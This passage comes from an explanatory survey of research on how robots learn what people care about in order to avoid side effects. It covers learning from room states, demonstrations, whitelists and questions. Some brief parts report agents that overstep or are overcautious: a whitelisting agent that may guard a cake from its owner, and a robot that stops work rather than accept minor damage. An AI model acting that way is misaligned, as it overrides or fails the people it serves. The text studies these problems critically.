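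Lindner and colleagues first ran Deep RLSP in the earlier gridworlds with the handwritten features, and it behaved as RLSP had there. They also tested a much simpler method that rewards any state whose features resemble those of the observed state. In the battery room, that method inferred that the robot should not use up batteries. In the room with the far-away vase, Lindner and colleagues count learning nothing about the vase as the correct result, because Alice's behaviour there is no evidence about it. Shah and colleagues had called the same result a limitation. Both descriptions are right, but a robot that learns nothing about the vase has no reason to avoid breaking it.

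The larger tests used the physics simulator MuJoCo, with bodies such as the "cheetah", which can learn to run. The algorithm received one or more snapshots of an agent trained on some task, including the speeds of its joints. From one snapshot of forward running, Deep RLSP produced an agent that scored 4,591 on average, against 13,236 for the original agent. With ten snapshots it scored 6,917. The simple method scored 6,466 from one snapshot, and on backward running it scored 12,443 against 5,730 for Deep RLSP. Simulating the past evidently matters little when one snapshot is enough to identify the task.

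It mattered more for a cheetah balancing on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of the balancing from a single snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. The simple method produced nothing similar. Lindner and colleagues had no score for balancing, so they judged the results by watching videos.

None of the MuJoCo tests measured side effects, so the evidence that the approach can prevent them still comes from gridworlds. Some of the difficulties in these tests would also matter in a home. The backward models were hard to train and their errors accumulated, so the algorithm simulated at most ten steps into the past, and results were worse at 30. A vase may have survived thousands of crossings, but a robot that can simulate only one of them has evidence worth 1.47 to 1. The learned rewards for balancing and jumping produced good behaviour only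 when the agent optimised them weakly. When it optimised them harder, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips.

Both algorithms assume that Alice already knows how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a similar assumption. It studies how an observer can infer the reward of someone who is still learning, and what can be guaranteed about the observer's predictions. This setting would suit a tenant who moved in last week and is still finding out where a vase is safe. But the observer in that work sees every state and action, while a robot on its first day sees only the current state of the room.

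Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) object in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that RLSP puts an extra burden on the designer, who has to supply the features. Deep RLSP removes some of this burden, though it did not use learned features in the rooms that test for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues' own method needs no features and rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It too has a weight, which they set by trying eight values and keeping the highest at which the agent still did its current task.

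### The missing exchange rate

RLSP can infer that vases matter and carpets do not, but it can't infer how much task reward a vase is worth. That depends on a weight, λ, which has to be set separately. Lindner and colleagues write that there is "no clear way" to set it, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. In their version, λ multiplies the inferred reward, so at zero the robot ignores that reward entirely. They started at zero and raised λ until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they had chosen task rewards that led to bad behaviour, so they knew a change was needed. The designer of a household robot doesn't know that in advance, and the first change in behaviour may not be the right one.

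The three-route room shows why an intact vase is not enough to determine how much a person minds breaking it. Let w be the penalty she attaches to breaking the vase. Under the Boltzmann model, she breaks it with probability e^−w / (2 + e^−w) per crossing. This is 1/3 when w is 0 and 0.02 when w is about 3.2, which match the careless and careful people in the earlier example. Ten safe crossings favour a w of 3.2 over a w of 0 by 47 to 1. But they favour a w of 10 over a w of 3.2 by only 1.2 to 1, even though a person with the higher penalty would accept a detour three times as inconvenient.

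The likelihood of an intact vase keeps rising with w, so no finite value fits best. Shah and colleagues keep the weights moderate with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped assumption that weights near zero are more likely than large ones. In this example, the width of the bell then largely determines the answer:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Learned w after ten safe crossings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
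| 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 |

Suppose walking through the vase would save the robot 3 points, in the same units. It breaks the vase with either of the narrower priors and goes around it with the widest, although the evidence is the same in all three cases. Shah and colleagues note that widening the prior has much the same effect as lowering λ. They also tried centring the prior on the task reward, which removes λ from the formula. The results were similar, but they still had to choose the standard deviation.

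Another problem is that Alice's reward and the task reward are in different units. The Boltzmann formula measures Alice's reward relative to the randomness of her behaviour, so a w of 3.2 means that she rarely makes mistakes. The task reward is in whatever points the designer chose, and we can't work out from the state of the room how to convert one into the other.

A room can still give some information about the exchange rate if avoiding the vase takes extra effort. Say there are only two routes, and the one around the vase takes Alice 4 more units of effort. If she didn't care about the vase, she would take the longer route less than 2% of the time. If w were 8, she would take it 98% of the time. A single crossing with the vase intact favours a w of 8 over a w of 0 by 55 to 1, which is better evidence than ten crossings where the detour takes no extra effort. It also suggests that w is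 more than about 4.

This is only a lower bound, though. An upper bound has to come from damage that people allowed. A bare patch where everyone cuts across the carpet suggests that they value the carpet less than avoiding the extra steps. Alice's used battery suggests that she values it less than a running train. Worn, broken or used-up things like these are harder to interpret than an intact vase.

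### Neglect, poverty and compromise

Lindner and colleagues describe Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that the reward inferred from a messy room will not favour cleanliness even when the task does. If Bob asks the robot to tidy up, the inferred reward conflicts with the task reward, and λ determines how much of the mess the robot leaves.

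Poverty can mislead the robot in the same way. Suppose a window has been cracked for ten months, and the robot assumes that an owner who minded would have had it repaired with probability 1/2 each month, while one who didn't mind would have left it. The unrepaired window then favours indifference by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. But if the owner could not afford a repair, the window would still be cracked however much she minded, so the ten months are no evidence of whether she minds.

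RLSP could in principle handle this case, since its model of the world could include what a repair costs and what the owner can pay. Lindner and colleagues stress that the agent has to separate what people could not control from what they arranged deliberately. A robot that sees only the window cannot tell whether the owner doesn't mind the crack or can't afford to fix it. If it wrongly concludes that the owner doesn't mind, it will be less careful with the windows of people who can least afford new ones.

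A shared home may be in a state that none of its occupants wanted. Suppose one flatmate likes the living room at 17 degrees and the other at 23, and they settle on 20. An algorithm that assumes a single Alice will infer that she likes 20 degrees and is mildly bothered by 17. If the robot lets the room cool to 17, one flatmate will be pleased and the other will be cold. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the limits people place on one another, and think that shared homes like this will probably need new algorithms. It also matters whose choices shaped the room.

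Even a room that one person arranged freely reflects more than her preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing methods of learning rewards from people also pick up their biases, beliefs and temporary states. Alice may walk around the vase because she wrongly believes it is an heirloom, and she would take the same route if it were one. RLSP would also not learn that some things people depend on matter if no human action produced them, such as the oxygen in the air.

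Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice where the inferred reward conflicts with her instructions and ask her what she wants, rather than add the two rewards. One question might be enough for the cracked window.

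## Inferring limits from demonstrations

A robot that watches people work can see which options they pass up, while one that first sees the room after they have finished can only guess what else they might have done. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal. The agent gets more reward the sooner it arrives, so it heads for the quicker lower bridge, where a lion is waiting. If it had watched a person take the longer route, it could have inferred that it should avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing why.

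Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) put the idea more generally in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. If a demonstrator could have earned a higher reward by doing something but chose not to, the demonstration is evidence that doing it is unacceptable.

### What a refusal shows

Suppose three members of a household do the same kind of job and cause disturbances of 1, 2 and 3. They share a tolerance limit τ and always keep to it, so τ is at least 3. Whether we can also infer an upper bound depends on what else they could have done. If the person who caused 3 knew of a better-paid option with a disturbance of 4, she would have taken it unless the limit ruled it out, so τ is less than 4. If she had no such option, τ could be 30. An option with a disturbance of 4 that paid less would not give an upper bound either, since she would have had no reason to choose it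 even if the limit allowed it.

People also pass up better options by mistake. As with the detour around the vase, a refusal is stronger evidence of a limit when the person gives up more by refusing. Under the same Boltzmann model, a refusal favours a limit by 3.7 to 1 if the rejected option was worth 1 point more, and by 21 to 1 if it was worth 3 points more.

The refusal could also come from a penalty weight instead of a limit. Anyone with a λ above 2 would turn down an extra unit of disturbance that gained 2 points. The robot can tell the two apart only if it sees her choose when the extra unit would gain her many more points. Someone who refuses at 2 points and accepts at 20 has a weight, or at least no limit between 3 and 4.

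Even if people are perfectly consistent, their demonstrations don't determine whether the robot may cause a disturbance of 3.5. The methods below resolve this ambiguity in different ways.

### Adding the most likely prohibition

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, generate paths that would have met the demonstrator's objective better than the one she took. They treat every such path as unsafe, because she would otherwise have preferred it. Their method identifies states that are guaranteed to be forbidden, but not necessarily all of them. In the household example, it would rule out the refused disturbance of 4 and leave undecided whether 3.5 is acceptable. If a rejected path crosses both a flowerbed and a wet floor, her refusal shows only that at least one of them is off limits.

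Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between such explanations by asking which makes the demonstrations most likely. They start with a model of someone who seeks reward, somewhat noisily, under a set of prohibitions C. The probability that this person takes an allowed path is:

P(path) = e^R(path) / Z(C)

R(path) is the total reward for a path, and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all the paths that the set of prohibitions C allows. Prohibiting high-reward paths makes Z smaller, so the remaining paths become more likely. At each step, the algorithm considers only prohibitions that allow every demonstrated path, and adds the one that removes the largest share of the paths a reward-seeker would take.

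Suppose a reward-seeker would cut across a flowerbed 70% of the time, pass it on the left 20% of the time and pass it on the right 10% of the time. The robot watches one person, who passes on the left. Forbidding the flowerbed raises the probability of her path from 20% to 67%. Forbidding the right-hand path as well raises it to 100%, although nothing suggests that anyone minds people walking there. Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search always ends by forbidding everything that no demonstrator did.

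To prevent this, their algorithm stops adding prohibitions when another would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated paths. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. In the flowerbed example, the first prohibition reduces the divergence by 1.20 and the second by 0.41. The algorithm would therefore forbid both paths with a stopping threshold of 0.1, the value they used, but only the flowerbed with a threshold of 0.5. So the designer no longer chooses the prohibitions by hand, but still chooses a threshold that affects how many there are.

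This number matters less with more demonstrations. If people may pass on the right, about a third of those who avoid the flowerbed will do so, and seeing one person do this is enough to rule out the second prohibition. The chance that ten people in a row would all pass on the left is then below 2%.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. The prohibitions it found were all real, but it missed some, including one on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so few demonstrations would have included that move even if it had been allowed. They then divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but did not mark every square of it, and it also forbade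 three empty squares. A lower stopping threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but would probably also have added more false prohibitions.

This method fixes the limit at zero in advance, and the algorithm learns only what the limit applies to. If even one person steps in the flowerbed once, the algorithm will not forbid stepping there.

Anwar and colleagues adapted the method to robots whose positions and movements vary continuously. They train a neural network to output a number near 1 for what is allowed and near 0 for what is forbidden. An agent learns to maximise reward under the current prohibitions, and then the network learns to forbid what the agent does but the expert doesn't. The designer again supplies the limit, a budget that Anwar and colleagues set just above zero because no policy could meet a budget of zero. The designer also sets a constant that discourages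 the network from forbidding too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a similar constant in its account of Scobee and Sastry's objective.

Anwar and colleagues' main test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 113 state variables that can walk backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden rule forbade it to go more than 3 units backwards from the origin. An agent trained with the learned prohibitions and one trained with a simpler method based on imitation both did as well as the expert. The two methods differed only when the prohibitions were applied to other robots.

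### Limits that hold on average

A householder who breaks a plate once a year does not treat breaking plates as strictly forbidden. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to such cases by learning a penalty for each violation, which is closer to a weight than to a limit.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the limit but applies it only to the average cost. It fixes the limit, β, in advance and learns only the cost function. The demonstrations still determine how much side effect is acceptable, because multiplying the limit and all the costs by the same number leaves the rule unchanged. For example, if β is 10 and the learned cost of a broken plate is 5, the agent may break two plates on average.

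Their algorithm raises the cost of other policies' behavior while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within β. If it had to learn only the cost of each broken plate, it would raise that cost until her own breakages used up the whole allowance. The average number of plates she breaks would then become the limit, even if she would have accepted more.

Gaurav and colleagues compared the constraints their method learned with the true ones in four small environments. Its mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, against 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the Anwar method may have needed more careful tuning. They also note that different constraints can explain the same behaviour, so a good match is not guaranteed.

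Kim and colleagues set the limit to the expert demonstrator's own level of violation. They prove that, with enough training, the resulting agent gets at least as much reward as the expert and is practically as safe. They consider exact recovery of the constraint a "red herring" in realistic problems, since an agent can be as safe as the expert without it. This is a good argument as long as the agent does the same task as the expert, but on a new task it has no expert's level to copy. Kim and colleagues then use a limit of zero and assume that the experts meet it on average.

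To infer limits that hold for new tasks, these methods also need demonstrations of many different tasks. One test used a maze where a simulated ant could walk through walls at a penalty of 1 per step. From a single task, the algorithm learned walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training on each task separately and combining the results did not work either, but training on all ten together recovered approximately the right walls.

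Identifying the constraint exactly would take far more experts. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible with as many suitably different experts as there are combinations of state and action, which is 400 in a grid with 100 cells and 4 moves. Each expert must also give up some reward because of the constraint. As in the household example, we can't learn whether a side effect of 4 is acceptable from a person who never wanted to cause more than 3.

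### Getting more from fewer demonstrations

One way to find people who press against a limit is to choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this to reduce the number of demonstrations needed, and tests the method on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm with seven joints. In the household example, the most useful request would be for a job in which a disturbance of 3.5 gives a noticeably better result than 3. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the results of Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to train a control barrier function, which a controller can use to keep a machine out of unsafe states.

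In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) infer constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Some earlier methods that learn from recordings also need examples of behaviour that may have violated the constraints, which can be dangerous to collect. Zhang and colleagues instead learn a model of how the robot moves and use it to simulate small changes to a demonstration that would have earned more reward. They treat these changes as violations. In simulated robot-control tasks, they report better safety than existing methods of this kind, with less data.

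Their method fixes the limit at zero and uses a neural network to learn the function the limit applies to. It assumes that each demonstration is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small, permitted change would have improved it. If a person overlooked a quicker way to load the dishwasher, the algorithm may classify the quicker way as forbidden.

### When nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted

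Most of these methods need to know the demonstrator's reward. Without it, a robot cannot tell whether someone took a longer route to avoid the flowerbed or to enjoy the view. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only what people did, not what they refused to do.

This method represents each demonstrator by expected totals for features such as speed or closeness to other cars. If two ways of driving both respect a limit on averages, so does any random mixture of the two. Any behavior whose expected totals fall within the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals is therefore safe as well. The agent learns both its cost functions and their limits from the edges of this hull.

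Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger region would be guaranteed safe. For any policy outside it, some combination of rewards and limits fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. In the household example, the region runs from 1 to 3. It excludes 3.5, which the method of Chou and colleagues left open, and 4, whether or not anybody refused it. It also excludes 0, because Lindner and colleagues don't assume that less disturbance is safer. For example, all three people may have fed the cat, and a robot that disturbs nothing would leave it hungry.

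Lindner and colleagues prove that a single penalty shared by all the demonstrators may not exist, so the simpler approach of learning one can fail. Suppose neighbours may cross a lawn three times a week on average, and two of them cross exactly three times. Each crossing saves the first neighbour 1 minute and the second 5. The penalty per crossing would have to equal 1 minute for the first neighbour, who would always cross if it were lower and never cross if it were higher. For the second it would have to equal 5 minutes, so no single penalty λ reproduces the limit they share. Kim and colleagues address this by scaling the learned constraint separately for each task.

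Lindner and colleagues tested their method in 10-by-10 gridworlds with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. Over 100 random runs, it consistently produced safe policies, but none of the methods that learned a reward or a penalty did. A second test used artificial demonstrations in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The agent stayed safe throughout and drove well after about 200 demonstrations. When it found no policy within the safe region, it defaulted to standing still before the intersection. Agents with learned penalties usually avoided crashing but ignored speed limits and safe distances, and they broke the rules more often when given a new goal.

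Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly at a new task. In the driving test, the agent learned from left and right turns and then drove straight without trouble, so the restriction did little harm there. A more general problem is that the method assumes every demonstration is safe. If a fourth member of the household carelessly caused a disturbance of 7, the limit would rise from 3 to 7.

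*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) learns unknown rewards together with the constraints. Its method sorts a mixed set of demonstrators into groups, learns each group's preferences, and looks for the constraints that all the groups share.

### Whitelisting permitted changes

In *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post under the name TurnTrout, Turner suggested whitelisting, in which an agent learns a list of permitted changes and is penalised for all others. The agent divides the world into objects and keeps probabilities for what kind of object each one is. It learns from videos of acceptable behaviour which kinds of object may turn into which others. Suppose its probability that an object is a vase falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and its probability that the object is a heap of shards rises by the same amount. The agent receives a penalty proportional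 to this 0.9 shift, unless vases turning into shards is on the list.

Permission works in one direction only, so a robot that is allowed to turn dirty plates into clean ones is not allowed to do the reverse. Permissions also combine, so if the robot is allowed to turn batter into dough and dough into bread, it is allowed to turn batter into bread.

Turner compared an ordinary learning agent with a whitelisting one in 100 random gridworlds, where both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly. The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent caused no side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise. However, the worlds were small, and the whitelisting agent received a set of object types that matched what could go wrong.

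The examples determine which kinds of change are allowed, but not how many. A robot shown a video of someone cracking two eggs would be allowed to crack every egg in the house. Turner mentions a possible quota equal to the number of such changes that would have happened without the robot, but that would forbid cracking even one egg if nobody else was cooking. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty.

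Turner argues that gaps in the list lead to missed opportunities, not unsafe behaviour, and that the agent could ask permission for an unlisted change that useful plans keep requiring. But he also describes the agent as "clingy", because it tries to stop people from causing unlisted changes. If the videos never showed anyone eating a cake, the agent might guard the cake from its owner. The agent also fails to detect other damage. A hard drive wiped with a magnet still looks like a hard drive, and the agent may dismiss a slow enough change as sensor noise. If it comes to see a tiled floor as separate tiles, it may no longer count pulling them up as a change to the floor.

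### When the agent differs from the demonstrator

All of these methods apply what they learn from one agent to another, which may have different abilities. Scobee and Sastry define constraints to include both what is forbidden and what is impossible. In their example, a general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular driver never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 m/s² because her engine can't. Both limits look the same in the data, so a robot with a stronger engine would treat her engine's limit as a rule too.

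The algorithm also needs an assumption about what the demonstrator could have done. Suppose a robot can reach the top shelf but the person it watches cannot. If the algorithm compares her with a reward-seeker that has the robot's reach, it will find that she never uses a convenient shelf and infer that the shelf is off limits. If it compares her with a reward-seeker that has her own reach, it will learn nothing about the shelf. The second mistake is more dangerous when the robot's extra ability can do damage. For example, if nobody in the house is strong enough to drag the piano across the parquet, their demonstrations can't show that doing so is unacceptable.

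A demonstrator who is more skilled than the robot causes a different problem. Suppose a waiter makes 20 trips an evening with five plates at a time and drops the stack once in 1,000 trips. He breaks 0.1 plates an evening on average. A robot that drops one stack in 20 would break 5 if it learned that carrying five plates at a time is allowed. If it instead learned a limit of 0.1 broken plates an evening, it would have to carry fewer at a time. Even with single plates it would need 100 trips, so it could drop at most one plate in 1,000. If it could not manage that, it would have to leave the tables uncleared, although the owner might happily have accepted one broken plate a night. The limit of 0.1 came from the waiter's skill and is weak evidence of how much breakage the owner would accept.

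Unusually careful people have the same effect. If the true limit in the household is 3.5 but the only person the robot watches never causes more than 1, a method that copies her level will set the limit at 1, and the robot will be safe but may be of little use. A clumsy demonstrator who breaks more than anyone would like pushes the limit up.

Some evidence suggests that learned limits can transfer to a different body or different surroundings. Anwar and colleagues gave the prohibitions learned from Ant to a simple point-shaped robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. With prohibitions from the two simpler methods, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent that ignored the rules, apparently because those prohibitions were too broad. Lindner and colleagues learned limits among very defensive drivers and tested them among very aggressive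 ones. The agent with the learned limits stayed safe, while one that copied the demonstrators' policies did not.

This favours learning limits on effects over copying actions. But the rule in the Ant experiment concerned a region of the floor, which is the same for any robot, and the driving test changed only the surrounding traffic. In neither experiment could the new agent cause damage in a way that the demonstrators could not.

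## Asking people: queries, approvals and corrections

A robot can't learn whether it may drag a piano by watching people who aren't able to drag it themselves. It could ask, but people would soon tire of questions about every chair and cup. Much of the research on asking is therefore about how to ask fewer questions. The rest is about what a robot can conclude from the answers, which is often less than it seems.

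### Choosing one question

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a building as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change free features, such as its own position, and that it must leave locked features alone. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until someone tells it otherwise. It starts with the best plan that changes only free features, and asks questions to find a better one.

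Many questions would be a waste of time. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can, and the quickest route crosses a carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best options are to go through a door and either move one of two boxes or go around them. No route that could be best involves a third box or another door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. To find the relevant features, the algorithm first plans as if every unknown feature were free. It then locks features that this plan would change, plans again, and repeats this until it finds no new ones.

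Suppose two relevant features remain, a carpet and a closed door, and the robot may ask about only one. A route over the carpet gains 10, one through the door gains 7, and one that is certainly safe gains 4. The robot can use the carpet or the door only if it has asked the householder about that feature and the answer was yes.

| What the householder would allow | Gain after asking about the carpet | Gain after asking about the door |
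|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Only the carpet | 10 | 4 |
| Only the door | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

Regret is the gain that the robot misses by asking one question instead of another. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that she would have allowed only the door. The robot then gains 4 when it could have gained 7, a regret of 3. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that she would have allowed only the carpet, and the regret is 10 − 4 = 6. The minimax-regret rule picks the question whose worst case is least bad, so the robot asks about the carpet. For a question Q about k features, the worst case is:

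MR(Q) = max over Q′ and F of [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)]

F is the set of features she would actually let the robot change, and Q′ is any k-feature question the robot could have asked instead. u(Q, F) is the gain from the best plan the robot knows to be safe after hearing her answer to Q.

The rule needs no estimate of how likely she is to say yes, which suits a robot in an unfamiliar house. But if the robot has one, the rule ignores it and can pick a poor question. For example, if she would allow a dirty carpet with probability 0.1 and an open door with probability 0.9, asking about the carpet gives an average gain of 4.6 and asking about the door gives 6.7, but the rule still picks the carpet. Zhang and colleagues also scored questions by expected regret, using a probability that the user says yes. This method beat a greedy alternative when that probability was moderate. When a yes was very unlikely,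 hardly any question helped, and when it was nearly certain, the greedy method did equally well.

The main tests used 1,500 randomly generated 6-by-6 grids with ten carpets each. The algorithm found a minimax-regret question every time, and its advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. These tests measure how well the robot chooses its questions, on the assumption that a person can answer them correctly.

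### What a yes permits

The yes-or-no answers in this scheme don't show how much the householder minds a side effect. A yes is like a penalty weight of zero on dirty carpets, and a no is like an infinite weight. She may want something in between. For example, she might accept a dirty carpet when the alternative is much slower but not when it is only slightly slower, and she can't express this by answering yes or no to "May I dirty the carpet?"

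Zhang and colleagues recognise that permission can be more limited than this. A user may let the robot move a box a short way, or leave interior doors open as long as the outside door stays closed. The robot can handle some of these cases by asking finer questions, such as whether it may open a door if it closes it afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues added this option, the greedy method asked two questions about the same door. The minimax-regret method asked one about the door and one about the carpet, because learning that the robot may leave the door open would save only the one step needed to close it.

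However, each refinement adds questions. The method also assumes that the robot can't infer anything about one feature from an answer about another, so it could ask a householder with ten identical rugs the same question ten times. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking about only one rug when the robot can be sure that the same answer applies to all of them.

### When the robot has no safe plan

The route example includes a route that is certainly safe. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) does not assume that there is one. The robot has to keep asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. It needs an estimate of the probability that each feature is free to do this.

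Suppose two routes lead to the switch. Both go through the same door, and then one crosses a rug and the other moves a box. The robot thinks she will allow the door with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box with probability 0.6 each. It is better to ask about the door first, even though she is more likely to allow the rug, because a no about the door rules out both routes. Starting with the door takes 1.7 questions on average, and starting with the rug takes 2.24.

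If she will almost certainly allow the door (0.9) but probably not the rug or the box (0.1 each), the robot should instead ask about the rug and the box first, because two refusals prove that no safe plan exists. This takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when it starts with the door.

Calculating the exact best order of questions is slow, taking about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, so Zhang and colleagues developed two faster rules. In their simulations, these rules came close to the best possible number of questions. When the robot has proved that no safe plan exists, it stops and tells the user it can't do the task safely.

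Stopping is the right response if the remaining plans would be dangerous, but most people would rather have the job done if those plans would only leave some dirt on a rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) make this objection in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. They want a robot that completes its task while reducing unavoidable side effects as far as it can.

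### Learning a penalty from feedback

The robot first collects feedback about which actions cause side effects. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for an action in any state, including states without feedback. Finally, it looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty within a fixed slack.

Because this robot generalises, it can learn about ten rugs from questions about a few. In one test, it pushes a box across a floor with several kinds of surface. Pushing the box over one surface does severe damage, for a penalty of 10, and over another does mild damage, for a penalty of 5. The robot doesn't know these penalties at the start, but once it learns that pushing a box over a certain surface is bad, it avoids that surface elsewhere too. In the other test, a car that drives fast through puddles gets a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise.

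Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback. The robot records a penalty of 0 for an acceptable action and 10 for an unacceptable one, except where it receives exact penalties. The results below are for cases where the robot could avoid all side effects.

| Feedback | What the robot learns from it | Result | Main bias or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | The true penalty | Far fewer side effects after 500 questions | People can seldom give exact numbers |
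| Strict approval | Any harmful action is unacceptable | Far fewer side effects after 500 questions | Mild and severe harm get the same penalty |
| Lenient approval | Only severely harmful actions are unacceptable | Less effective | No information about mild harm |
| Corrections | In that state, every action except the person's is unacceptable | Needed the fewest samples | Harmless alternatives count as harmful |
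| Demonstrations | The robot's planned action is unacceptable wherever it differs from the person's | Unreliable, but better than no feedback | No information about places the person did not go |
| Exploration | The penalty for each action it tries | Learned enough in a reasonable number of attempts | Mostly covers the area around its usual route |

Corrections look best in this comparison, but they take more human effort than the number of samples suggests. Someone has to watch the robot the whole time, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein pointed out in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). Approving an action takes less effort, though it can be hard to judge one action without knowing what the robot will do next. Demonstrations don't require anyone to supervise the robot.

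Corrections and demonstrations also make the robot too cautious in some places. Suppose the householder stops the robot in front of a rug and steers it left. Going right may have been just as good, but the robot gives it a penalty of 10. If something later blocks the left, the robot has no reason to prefer going right to crossing the rug.

Approvals have a different problem, since the answer depends on how much harm the person tolerates. A strict person rejects an action that leaves a faint mark, and a lenient one allows it. The robot records a penalty of 10 if the action is rejected and 0 if it is allowed, although the true penalty is 5. This matters most when some harm is unavoidable. If every route crosses either the severe surface or the mild one, strict approval gives both a penalty of 10, and the robot has no reason to take the milder route. In the tests, strict approval did worse when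 the robot could not avoid side effects altogether, while demonstrations matched the other methods in those cases.

None of these forms of feedback helps much if the robot cannot represent what the person is reacting to. When Saisubramanian and colleagues left the surface type out of the robot's description of the floor, the same action seemed acceptable at one moment and unacceptable at the next, and the robot learned much less about avoiding damage.

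These experiments also idealised people by using simple rules to produce the feedback. A strict approver rejected every harmful action and could do so thousands of times. Real people get bored, miss things and give different answers when the wording of a question changes.

### Who sets the slack

The learned penalties determine which side effects the robot tries hardest to avoid, but they do not set the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues first try to calculate it. Their algorithm finds the best plan for the task, forbids every action that causes a side effect, and finds the best plan again. The difference in how well the two plans do the task is the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid all side effects. If the quickest route takes 20 minutes and the quickest one without side effects takes 23, the slack is 3 minutes.

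The user has to set the slack if no harmless plan exists, because the calculation then has no finite answer, or if the calculated slack is more than she will accept. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that would take ten times as long if it avoided a rug. The user may prefer some dirt on the rug to the delay.

The calculated slack therefore depends on the task and the layout of the room, and does not reflect how much the householder would give up for a clean rug. It can also be too large for the damage it prevents. If a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3 and a slack of 50% reduces it to 0, the algorithm returns 50%, even if the damage behind that penalty of 3 is trivial. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people may not want this trade-off, and that their algorithm does not look for a better one.

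In tests where side effects were unavoidable, the researchers set the slack themselves at 15% of the task's expected cost, because the calculated slack had usually been within 15% when side effects were avoidable. This is reasonable for an experiment, but the value reflects the layout of the test grids rather than anyone's tolerance for side effects.

Slack does have an advantage over a penalty weight, because nobody has to decide how many minutes a dirty rug is worth. With slack, multiplying every penalty by 100 leaves the robot's plan unchanged. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a weighted penalty, using the best weight they found between 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted method did poorly with learned penalties and much better with the true ones. But they had to adapt it to their setting, so the comparison was not direct.

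The ratios between penalties still matter. With penalties of 10 and 5, the car treats soaking one pedestrian as no worse than splashing through two puddles with nobody nearby. Saisubramanian and colleagues define the penalty to allow it to depend on a user's tolerance, but they set both numbers themselves in their experiments.

A person can sometimes help more by changing the room than by answering questions. If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't avoid it, but the householder could roll it up. In a second method from the same work, a person states how much side effect she will tolerate and looks at the robot's planned route. If the expected damage exceeds her tolerance, she looks for a change to the room that would prevent enough damage to outweigh the effort of making it. Her choice also gives the robot some evidence of how much she values the rug, so if she won't spend a minute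 rolling it up, the robot should probably not spend an hour going around it.

### Choosing where and how to ask

Each kind of feedback has weaknesses, so a robot might do better by combining several kinds. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a method that chooses both the states to ask about and the form of the question.

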